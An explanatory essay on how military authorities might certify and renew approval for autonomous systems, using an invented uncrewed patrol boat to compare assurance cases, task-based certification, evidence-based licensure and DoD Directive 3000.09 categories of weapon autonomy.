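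In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the JSP 936 directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026; summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow carried out a structured interpretive review of the directive's requirements. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance but that applying it will require further methods, guidance and organisational capability. A review of requirements can identify likely difficulties but cannot measure how often projects encounter them.

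Procurement also lags behind the directive. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that contracts do not yet set concrete terms for the duty to monitor AI in service and keep assuring it after changes. A supplier could therefore meet its contract by delivering a sound case for the invented boat, with no obligation to update that case when the first retrained classifier makes it obsolete.

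### An American framework from 2025

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes an approach built more explicitly on claims. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This covers effectiveness as well as safety, so developers could not support the claim for a patrol boat that was safe only because it never left harbour.

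The process has three phases. During preparation, developers describe the system and its uses, break the top claim into smaller ones, and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it. They then test the system, fix problems and test again, adding to the case until the reviewers accept it. Once the system is in service, its operators and developers monitor it, manage changes, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major modifications.

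Kapusta and colleagues want a single case because separate approvals can miss dangers that none of them covers. A cyber team may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks mechanical reliability, and neither considers a doctored sensor input that makes a robot move dangerously. For the invented boat, the equivalent might be a pattern painted on another vessel's hull that makes the classifier report a buoy. If the case had to show that the boat recognises vessels whose crews are trying to deceive it, someone would have to check for this kind of attack.

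The framework does not set a standard of proof. Developers set the criteria by which others express their confidence, and a system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. A badly reasoned case that the stakeholders accepted would meet that definition. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will require more detail on the steps and on how they fit existing policy.

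### Persuasion, confidence and upkeep

Acceptance is a poor test of a case because the people who write it usually want the system approved. The best-known example, described in the Nimrod Review, is the safety case that BAE Systems and the ministry's project team drew up for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. It missed the risk of the fire that destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with 40 per cent of the hazards still open, and the independent adviser supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

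Powell and Oswald (2024), who designed an assurance framework for British national security, list the same danger among the general challenges of AI assurance that their framework is meant to address. They warn that a case is only as good as the people who assess it, and that weak scrutiny can make it a formality that gives a false sense of security.

Defenders reply that an explicit argument at least gives a sceptic something to attack. They can point to Haddon-Cave's own conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is one inquiry's judgement, made with hindsight, about one type of aircraft. It supports the claim that a good case can find faults, but it cannot show that engineers find more faults by writing one than by spending the same months on extra tests. An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving two teams the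 same system with the same planted faults, having one team build a case while the other only tests, and counting the faults each finds.

Reviewers may also disagree about a case written in good faith. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which came out of discussions with stakeholders in the ExamAI project, identifies the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. Auditors need expertise in both safety and data science.

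A numerical score is hard to use as such a criterion because it depends on how the possible errors in the claims are related, which reviewers rarely know. Suppose the invented boat's top claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and the reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the possible errors are independent, they should be about 60 per cent sure of all ten together, since 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.6. If the claims could only be false all at once, through a single cause such as a wrong assumption about the harbour, the figure is 95 per cent. If no two of them could be false together, it is 50 per cent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

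More elaborate formulas have not solved this. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. The techniques' inventors had usually offered a worked example instead of an experiment. Many defenders of assurance cases are content without a score and would instead have the author state the doubts in words and narrow the claims, as the navy did with its speed limit at dawn. Richard and colleagues likewise conclude that narrow claims with declared uncertainty can be supported where broad ones cannot.

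The cost of upkeep is a harder objection to answer. If the builder replaces the invented boat's daylight camera, someone must reread every claim that rests on pictures from the old one, and then every claim that depends on those. The work may also involve several companies, because the ExamAI proposal has the supplier, manufacturer and operator maintain a single case together, and a supplier may not want to reveal how its component works. On cost, the project argues that a case lets engineers concentrate on what contributes to safety. That saving is likely to be largest when they first plan the tests, and smaller by the tenth software update.

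Software can do some of the clerical work. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework for continuous certification that produces and timestamps a new assurance record whenever developers patch a system, so the authority can follow what changed and why. If claims are well linked to reports, a tool could also list every claim that depends on Sea Trial Report 6. An engineer would still have to decide whether the new camera detects a wooden dinghy as well as the old one did.

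## The view that certification should be granted task by task and renewed

A navy that keeps a single assurance case for the invented boat may, by the tenth software update, be putting more effort into the case than into testing the boat. Some engineers conclude that the authority should grant permission one task at a time, starting where the evidence is best, instead of trying to reach one decision about the whole system. Each permission would lapse unless new evidence supported it.

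Navies already authorise people task by task. A junior officer first keeps watch under supervision, then alone in open water, and only later in a crowded strait. Navies don't wait for the officer to stop developing before granting the first of these, because training and experience keep changing what the officer can do. Software that changes every month also has no final build, so an authority that waits for one will either never certify the system or keep the navy on an old version.

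Aviation regulators have widened permissions for machines in a similar way. From 1985 American regulators let approved airlines fly certain twin-engined airliners up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, instead of the usual 60. In 1988 they made a 180-minute limit available to airlines with about a year's experience at 120. Years of flying gave the regulators evidence about engine failures that no test programme could have supplied beforehand. But an engine failure rate is a single quantity that engineers can measure over many thousands of flights, whereas "avoids collisions" covers many different kinds of encounter.

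### Task-based certification in the 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 officially describes the method, which it calls task-based certification. The guidebook is advisory and mainly for independent government test teams. It covers military systems that act physically on their own, from early simulation through to testing after acceptance. It also recommends assurance cases, so a programme could certify tasks separately and still write a structured argument for each.

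Task-based certification judges whether a system can perform the tasks its mission needs, instead of checking individual requirements as pass or fail. Testers break the mission into tasks and subtasks, then build realistic scenarios for them, including threats and unexpected events. They set measures for each task, such as accuracy, time to completion and safety. After each round of tests, they adjust the system and the scenarios. The authority certifies only the tasks with enough evidence behind them and adds more as the system matures. The table shows how this might look for the invented boat, with invented results.

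| Task | Measure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a drawn route by day | Distance from the route | Within 20 metres in all 60 runs | Certify for six months |
| Avoid collisions by day | Closest distance to other craft | At least 100 metres in all 200 runs | Certify for six months |
| Avoid collisions at night | Closest distance to other craft | Under 100 metres in 4 of 80 runs | Withhold |
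| Follow a selected vessel by day | Losses of contact | None in 50 runs in open water; 9 in 50 runs in traffic | Certify for six months in open water only |

The navy could start daylight patrols while the builder worked on the night failures. A conventional certificate could also restrict the boat to daylight, but under the task-based method the missing tasks are planned for later, and the authority expects to return to them. The six-month limits in the table are an addition to the guidebook's method, since the guidebook mainly describes adding tasks and sets no expiry date.

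The Department of Defense guidebook suggests using performance growth curves to help decide when a system is ready for more. Testers plot how measures such as major failures, incorrect decisions or losses of control change over time, then fit a statistical model to estimate when performance will be good enough. Suppose operators of the invented boat intervene nine times per hundred hours in September, six times in October and four times in November. The boat may be improving, or it may be meeting fewer yachts as winter approaches. The guidebook warns that most of these models don't account for changes in the environment.

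### Licensing a system for how it reasons

An earlier proposal, evidence-based licensure (EBL), would look inside the system as well as at its results. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon, set it out in 2016, and *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) summarises it. The proposal is that testers should gather evidence throughout development and use, since they cannot try every situation. A certifying authority would then license the system within the limits that testing had identified.

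Sometimes the licence would cover only a particular combination of people and machine. Tate compares this with driving, where a car's approval for the road does not cover off-road military operations and a driver's car licence does not cover motorcycles. A licence for the invented boat might therefore name a software version and require an operator who has completed a course in night control.

The more demanding part of the proposal concerns the system's reasoning. If a vehicle hits a tree, Tate wants testers to be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not understand that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each failure needs a different repair. Records of the system's reasoning would also expose lucky successes. The invented boat might keep a safe distance from a dinghy only because it was turning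 away from a false echo, and a test that measured only distance would count the run as a pass. Tate argues that if a system consistently acts for the right reasons, certifiers can be more confident about situations they never tested.

How far testers can do this depends on the design. On the invented boat, separate components produce the radar detection, the classifier's label, the collision rule applied and the rudder order, so testers can log each of them, but not the classifier's reason for calling a dinghy a buoy. If the builder had trained one large network to turn camera pictures directly into rudder orders, testers would have almost no intermediate steps to record. An authority that adopted EBL would therefore have reason to prefer designs with separate stages, even if a single network scored slightly better in trials.

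EBL would also require a reorganisation, which Tate expects to be a major cultural and organisational challenge. He wants to remove the divisions between systems engineering, developmental testing, operational testing, acceptance testing and reassessment after deployment. He points out that military safety boards already operate much like certifying bodies, but their work is not well integrated with other testing.

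### Testing when the baseline keeps moving

Acceptance testing normally happens when the builder presents a finished product. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 conference paper from the British defence company QinetiQ, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs argue that for autonomous systems there may be "no stable baseline" to accept. A system that learns may change during a test, so that repeating the test gives a different result. Ideas about how to use the system also change during testing. Freezing the invented boat's classifier would stop the learning, but the navy could still decide halfway through the trials to use the boat to escort ferries.

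Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that conventional tests provide only a snapshot, and they call for regular requalification and robust configuration management. Requalification depends on configuration management because nobody can decide what to retest without knowing what has changed since the last certificate. Each test needs an exact baseline, even if that baseline lasts only a month. QinetiQ operates test ranges for the Ministry of Defence and would gain from more frequent testing, which is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but the argument about changing baselines does not depend on who runs the ranges.

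Their paper also describes how to widen trials in steps, using an uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside fast jets. Engineers first simulate everything, then feed live data from real aircraft to the software on the ground. Next, the uncrewed aircraft flies with simulated companions. After that, real jets fly too, but in separate airspace, and testers gradually reduce the distance as their confidence grows. The separation at each step limits the harm a serious mistake can do.

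Frequent updates also require continuous testing, in which tests run throughout development. In ordinary software work, a computer repeats a set of tests whenever a programmer changes the code. The invented boat's builder could similarly replay recorded encounters through each new version overnight and take only the promising versions to sea. But if the new version turns earlier than the old one did, a real fishing boat might react differently, while the fishing boat in the recording will do what it did before. The builder would need a simulator with vessels that respond, or more sea trials, to test what follows the turn. Rules for regression tests then have to specify which earlier results still count.

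### The argument from speed

American weapons programmes take so long that a final build is an awkward goal. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reports that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver an initial capability. In 2019 the average for 82 programmes was 10 years. A classifier updated monthly would go through more than 140 versions in 12 years.

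GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product, and keep asking users for feedback. They first field a version with just enough capability to be useful, then improve it. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely lacked them, although those two routes account for most weapons spending. Oakley presented the same findings in *Weapon Systems Testing* at a symposium in April 2026.

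The department agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. MeriTalk reports that the rejection came from the Navy and concerned its own test policy. In November 2025, after GAO had drafted the report, the defence secretary ordered a wider overhaul of acquisition that included less test oversight and a more adaptable approach to testing. GAO did not assess whether the overhaul would solve the problems it had found. Less oversight and more frequent testing are different reforms, and cuts to the staff who check tests could make it harder to carry out frequent renewals well.

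GAO's findings support testing in cycles, which task-based certification needs, but do not show that certifying by task is faster. They also weaken the claim that testing causes the delays. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals the unrealistic plans that many programmes start with, though programmes often blame delays on the problems that tests uncover. A badly planned boat would also fail its first task certificate, but the navy would find out sooner and at less cost.

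*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers more practical ways to save time. It recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each have to build their own. It also recommends that programme offices keep revising their main measures with testers and operators, since a good technical score may not correspond to good performance in the field. CNAS also wants test-safety rules to reflect the different risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. The invented boat has nobody aboard but could still endanger people in kayaks, so testers could take more risks in an empty bay than in the harbour. All these measures would help under any of the three views of certification.

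### The British review and the rules for uncrewed vessels

British ministers have argued for speed more bluntly. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told MPs that "Enough is enough when it comes to regulation", according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain to buy thousands of drones and vows faster rollout*. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence opened a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) gives three reasons: a government target to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent, overlaps between civilian and military rules, and a wish for innovation at "wartime pace".

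The Ministry of Defence's call for evidence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), covers safety and operational rules from development to deployment, but not procurement. It gave respondents three weeks to reply. Although it acknowledges "the imperative of safety", its questions are about burdens, barriers and ways to move faster, and none is about where the rules might be too weak. The answers are therefore likely to be better evidence of where the rules cause delay than of where they allow danger. SMI, a maritime industry body, welcomed the review in its response and asked for rules that enable innovation and support industry.

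No outcome of the review appears to have been published, but ministers have announced related measures. UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* reports that in July the defence minister Luke Pollard pointed to planned "sandbox" powers, which would let companies try a product under temporary, relaxed rules while a regulator monitors them. The UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says the Regulating for Growth Bill would create these powers and offer a route from successful trials to permanent rule changes, with maritime autonomy as one example. The October Budget added a drone regulation unit led by the Ministry of Defence. According to Browning (2026), in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment*, the government had not yet explained how the unit would work or which regulations it might adapt.

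Like task-based certification, sandboxes start with a limited permission and widen it as evidence arrives. But a successful sandbox shows only that the country can safely relax a rule. The authority must still decide whether a particular boat is fit for a particular task.

The rules for uncrewed surface vessels remain unsettled. In September Pollard told Parliament that work on their regulation and classification was continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator, the ministry's regulator for activities at sea (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). He added that all autonomous vessels the Royal Navy operates already come under Defence Maritime Regulations. Builders also have to deal with civilian rules, which can restrict the sea testing they need to gather evidence for any kind of certificate. The Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world’s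 fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up* acknowledges that much of the relevant law predates autonomous vessels, and London Business News' *Labour's defence failure exposed* quotes an industry group, Autonomous UK, complaining of size limits on vessels under test in British waters.

### Where the comparison with a human licence weakens

A driving examiner can pass someone after less than an hour because human abilities tend to go together. A driver who notices cyclists in time will almost certainly notice a horse, even if none appeared during the test. Psychologists have found since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A classifier's abilities may be less closely linked, so it may recognise trawlers better than any lookout and still miss a paddleboarder whom a child would spot.

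Supporters can answer that they certify tasks separately to avoid assuming that success at one carries over to another. But even within a task such as "avoid collisions by day", which includes paddleboarders, barges under tow and capsized dinghies, the authority has to infer from the encounters it tested how the system will handle the others. Testers can measure whether abilities go together in a particular system. They could keep back a set of scenarios and check, over twenty successive versions, whether scores in the regular tests predict scores in the hidden ones. If they do, a short renewal test is informative; otherwise, the authority needs broader tests at every renewal.

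A neural network that engineers retrain on new examples may also lose some of its skill on old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, whereas an officer who learns to handle a tug can still read a chart. A task certificate therefore has to name the software version it covers, as the configuration view requires. One update may affect several certificates. On the invented boat, vessel-following and collision avoidance both use the classifier, so if engineers retrain it to follow speedboats, earlier evidence that the boat avoids buoys may no longer hold.

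Tasks do not stay separate at sea either. Suppose the invented boat is following a suspect vessel when a ferry crosses between them. The boat has to break off, avoid the ferry and decide whether to resume. Tests of each task alone may never include that sequence. Or engine trouble might delay the boat until after sunset, when it is not certified to avoid collisions. The authority must decide beforehand whether the boat should then stop, hand control to the operator or continue slowly. The Department of Defense guidebook separately recommends testing complete missions alongside other crewed and uncrewed craft, which would catch some of these problems. But that brings back a test of the whole system, and testers would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the authority added a task.

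The guidebook itself lists several drawbacks. Realistic scenarios and suitable measures take time to develop, and the tests may need simulators, facilities and experts. Judging a task that involves complex decisions can be subjective. Two examiners reading the same log might disagree about whether the invented boat broke off its pursuit too early. Renewal adds to the work. If each monthly update reopened the decision on all four tasks in the table, the authority would have to make 48 decisions a year. Separating critical code from the rest could reduce that number, but only where the tasks do not share components. The guidebook also assumes that the system will gain abilities over time, which some systems do not need to do. A boat that only ever follows one route by day might take less work to certify once.

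The guidebook's account of the method names no programme that has certified a system this way. For further help it refers readers to a 2014 paper on setting requirements for information systems, which are very different from a licensed warship. The nearest working example is civilian. California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. In October 2023, after a car operated by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her along a San Francisco street, the state suspended Cruise's two driverless permits but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. The permits differ by the degree of human supervision more than by task, and the cars drove in peacetime traffic, where nobody was jamming their sensors. Still, separate permits let the state withdraw part of a permission without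 starting again, which would have been harder with a single certificate for the whole system.

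## Defining the autonomy that is authorised

Certifying vessel-following as a separate task is little help if the certificate only names the task. Suppose a ferry comes between the invented patrol boat and the trawler it is following. The boat breaks off to avoid the ferry, then resumes following without asking the operator. One tester records a pass because the operator had selected the trawler, but another records a failure because she thinks the selection lapsed when the boat broke off. Running the test again would not help, because they have the same log and disagree about what the boat was allowed to do.

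Before the tests begin, someone therefore has to write down what the boat is authorised to do on its own. Otherwise the testers will decide this themselves, one run at a time, and probably inconsistently.

### Why one level for the whole system is too coarse

Many organisations describe autonomy with a numbered scale. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, has used four degrees for ships: automated processes with a crew aboard, remote control with a crew aboard, remote control without one, and full autonomy. The middle two differ only in whether anyone is on the ship, and a tester cannot infer from that what the software may do. A study from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, cites this scale as one of many misleading ones.

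Their own scale has a similar fault. It runs from manual and remote control through five numbered degrees. At degree 3, a system works independently in a defined environment and a person can override it. At degree 4, the environment is less restricted, and at degree 5, nobody can override the system. If the hypothetical boat avoids a dinghy in its home harbour while its radio link is down, its location fits degree 3, but nobody can override it, which fits degree 5.

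A single autonomy level also hides differences between functions. On the invented boat, the classifier never moves the rudder, the collision rules move it without the operator's approval, and vessel-following starts only after the operator chooses a vessel. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, recommend that documents identify which subsystems are automatic, which are under remote control and which make their own decisions. They warn that a commander may otherwise expect an "autonomous" craft to keep working under jamming when it depends on a radio link.

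A vessel's level of autonomy can also change during a voyage. Spayne and colleagues say people should be able to raise or lower it, for the whole vessel or for one subsystem. Their interviewees described developers of ships and cars who left out manual controls because they expected nobody to need them, then had to add them later or abandon trials.

### What the entry for each function contains

The file needs a separate entry for each function. Each entry states what the system may do unaided, in which mode and within what operating envelope, and what role the human has. It also states what ends the authority and what the system does next (the fallback). The table shows completed entries for two functions of the invented boat, which has three modes: Patrol, in which it follows a drawn route; Follow; and Remote, in which the operator steers.

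| Field | Avoiding collisions | Following a selected vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided action | Change course and speed to stay at least 100 metres from other craft | Steer and adjust speed to stay about 300 metres behind the vessel; never choose or change the vessel |
| Mode | Patrol and Follow; in Remote it may only warn the operator | Follow, which only the operator can start |
| Operating envelope | Harbour approaches; sunrise to sunset, at half speed in the first and last hours; visibility of at least two kilometres | The same, but only in open water outside the shipping lanes and with a working radio link |
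| Human role | An operator on watch, who need not approve each turn | An operator who selects the vessel and confirms the choice every 15 minutes |
| What ends the authority | Sunset, poor visibility, failure of required equipment, or the operator taking the helm | Any collision-avoidance manoeuvre, 20 seconds without sight of the vessel, loss of the link, a missed confirmation, or leaving the envelope |
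| Fallback | Alert the operator; if nobody takes the helm within 30 seconds, stop and signal that the boat cannot manoeuvre | Return to the drawn route in Patrol; follow again only if the operator selects the vessel again |

Under this entry, the invented boat failed the ferry test. Its manoeuvre ended its authority to follow the trawler, yet the boat resumed following it without a new selection. The navy could have chosen the opposite rule, but the testers would still have needed to know which rule applied.

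A fallback cannot rely on whatever has just failed. Handing control to the operator does not work when the link is down, so the table includes a step for when nobody answers. Stopping is not always safe either, since a stationary boat in a ferry channel may be in more danger than a moving one. The fallback therefore needs its own tests. Sunset is predictable, though fog may not be, so the navy should plan each route to bring the boat home before dark.

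Someone or something must also be able to observe each boundary of the envelope. If neither the invented boat nor its operator can measure visibility, a two-kilometre visibility limit will not stop the boat from sailing into mist. Jamming is harder still to observe, because a false satellite signal can make the boat appear to be inside its permitted waters when it is not. The boat could compare its satellite position with the coastline on its radar, and the entry would then specify how large a discrepancy ends the boat's authority.

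### Writing permissions that testers can check

According to the 2025 Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable. "Avoid collisions" is too broad, because a boat that never leaves the quay satisfies it. "Turn thirty degrees to starboard when a vessel is within 300 metres ahead" is too narrow, because in a tight channel the turn could put the hypothetical boat on a sandbank, and the tester would still have to record a pass. "Behave as a prudent mariner would" is untestable, because two mariners may disagree about whether the boat did.

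The international collision regulations contain wording of this last kind. They require action in ample time and good seamanship, and a trained officer judges what that means in a particular encounter. The invented boat's builder has to replace "ample time" with a distance or a number of seconds. A hundred metres may be plenty for a rowing boat but far too little for a loaded tanker, so the file should record who chose the figure and why.

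### What civil practice adds

Developers of driverless cars pair an operating domain with behavioural competencies, the things the car must be able to do in that domain. Researchers at the University of California listed 28, including merging at high speed and responding to emergency vehicles, and American federal guidance repeated the list in 2016. The domain determines which competencies matter, so a car that never leaves city streets does not need to merge onto a motorway. If the invented boat worked in harbour approaches with tugs, it would have to recognise a tow and never pass between the tug and its barge. A list like this helps testers notice when an envelope includes a situation that nobody has tested.

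In aviation, a minimum equipment list sets out which equipment may be broken when an aircraft departs, and on what conditions. An aircraft with faulty ice protection, for example, may be allowed to fly only where no icing is expected. Equipment failures can thus narrow the operating envelope without ruling out all operation. If the invented boat's thermal camera fails, the boat should lose its authority to operate when the sun is low, because only that camera found the wooden dinghies in the dawn trials. If the radar fails, the boat should lose all authority to avoid collisions autonomously. An aircraft's crew can notice many faults, but the boat must detect salt on its own lens or rely on the operator to notice that the picture has blurred.

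Civil practice is less useful when an opponent can exploit the system's limits. Few people gain by luring a driverless car out of its operating domain, but a smuggler who knows the example boat's limits could enter a shipping lane to make it stop following. The navy may accept this risk or keep the exact limits secret, but the operator and whoever writes the tests need to know them.

### Directive 3000.09: categories and senior review

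The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as DoD Directive 3000.09, categorises weapons by who selects the target. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the invented boat unless the navy armed it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, and time the shot. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. An armed boat that chose its own targets would therefore count as autonomous even if someone ashore could stop it.

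Autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, staffed installations or deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt if they target only objects, such as missiles or drones, and not people. For crewed platforms and staffed installations, this exemption covers only defence against urgent or mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent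 military need.

At the first review, the officials mainly examine the design and the plans. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete each engagement within a time and area that match its commanders' intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. These requirements resemble the invented boat's entries for envelope, ending and fallback. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review.

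For the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and readable displays, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. A full legal review must be complete. The directive sets no pass mark. For the first review, it requires plans to test to a standard consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so the officials decide how much evidence is enough.

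Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the officials apply these tests. A Pentagon spokesperson said that, up to March 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although people often describe it as requiring one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office made this mistake about the previous version in 2021. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official made the same claim about the current version in June 2026. The phrase is therefore a poor way to describe the human role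 in a file. It is also too vague to test, whereas a tester can check whether the invented boat's operator confirms the selection every 15 minutes.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No updated directive had surfaced by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo about a new command for autonomous warfare, and the milestones she describes do not include a revised directive. The department may have issued an update without publishing it, but it cleared the 2023 version for public release, so that version, dated 25 January 2023, appears to be still in force.

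The memorandum gives little indication of what the new version should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Other policy is already changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that targeting doctrine revised in April describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has backed its own rules.

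Yearly reviews could change the meaning of a category while a weapon is in service. A file that relies on a category should therefore cite the directive by date and describe the permitted actions in plain words.

### Disputes over the definitions

In July 2026 Just Security published an argument that people apply the existing categories inconsistently. Semi-autonomous weapons are defined by their intended use, so a force can field a weapon that is able to choose its own targets and call it semi-autonomous because policy tells operators to choose them. The file should therefore record what the software can do as well as what the rules allow. If the invented boat's software could follow any vessel that the classifier marked as suspicious, testers would need to check that nobody could switch on that function by accident.

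Just Security also describes the term "specific target group" as unclear. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The invented boat has a milder version of this problem when its trawler disappears among other fishing boats. The limit of 20 seconds without sight of the vessel is one way to resolve it.

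CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover the software that selects targets and commands weapons. The directive's definition is based on function, but people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. This reading of the text is sound, although CSIS also includes any military software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The narrower point about software that selects targets matters even for an unarmed boat. If a program ashore chose which vessel to follow, the boat's own software would behave exactly as before, but the entry's requirement that a person make the selection would not be met.

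The terms "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" also cause confusion. In Spayne and colleagues' scheme, an automatic fire alarm sounds when one detector senses smoke. An automated system combines several sensors by fixed logic, so engineers can list every response in a table. An autonomous system processes so much information that no table could list all its responses. In their example, an autonomous system seals a burning compartment with engineers inside to save the ship. They interviewed twenty people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, and most confused automated with autonomous, although they knew systems such as the Phalanx anti-missile gun in detail.

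That result is partly a matter of definition. Spayne and colleagues call the concept of autonomy vague, so some interviewees may have been using a different definition. Under the study's scheme, the invented boat's hand-written collision rules would count as automated, however long the boat sailed alone. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, complex programmed rules count as AI, and the boat would be autonomous. People who disagree about the label could still agree that the boat may turn without human approval.

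### Fixed, argued or growing authority

Suppose the navy wants the invented boat to patrol when visibility is only 1.5 kilometres, but all its daylight test runs took place at two kilometres or more. Someone who holds the configuration view would treat the envelope as part of what the authority certified, and refuse the patrol until testers had made runs in the lower visibility. The directive takes a looser form of this position. It requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved, which leaves room to argue about smaller differences.

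A defender of assurance cases would let the navy argue that visibility of 1.5 kilometres leaves a wide margin, because the boat needs to detect small craft at 300 metres. A reviewer might reply that haze also reduces contrast, and that the classifier has never been shown a grey dinghy against a grey sky. If the navy could answer with evidence it already had, the authority might widen the envelope without new trials. The same reasoning could also show that the two-kilometre limit was too lenient.

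Under the task-based view, the navy would begin with a temporary entry for hazy weather, perhaps at half speed and with the operator watching only this boat, and would relax the conditions as good runs accumulated. Spayne and colleagues propose something similar for whole systems, with interim accreditation for a specific environment followed by full accreditation after extensive use. The authority could withdraw either at any time. Their scheme also includes an early check on whether a function needs to be autonomous at all, given the cost of assuring it. If only a few days a year are hazy, the operator might take the helm on those days instead.

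The configuration and assurance-case views differ on whether an argument can extend authority beyond the conditions of the tests. The navy could gather evidence on this by recording the performance it expects whenever it widens an envelope by argument, and later running trials in the new conditions. The authority would have reason to accept more such arguments if the predictions usually held, but should insist on tests first if they often failed.

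## Recording exactly which system was tested

A sea trial can check a navy's prediction of how the invented patrol boat will perform in haze only if the trial and the prediction concern the same system. Suppose the navy now owns two of the boats, and the builder supplies their software in numbered releases. Both boats display "version 3.2" on the operator's screen, but between the two deliveries one of the builder's engineers retrained the classifier to cope better with spray. She didn't change the release number because she hadn't changed the code.

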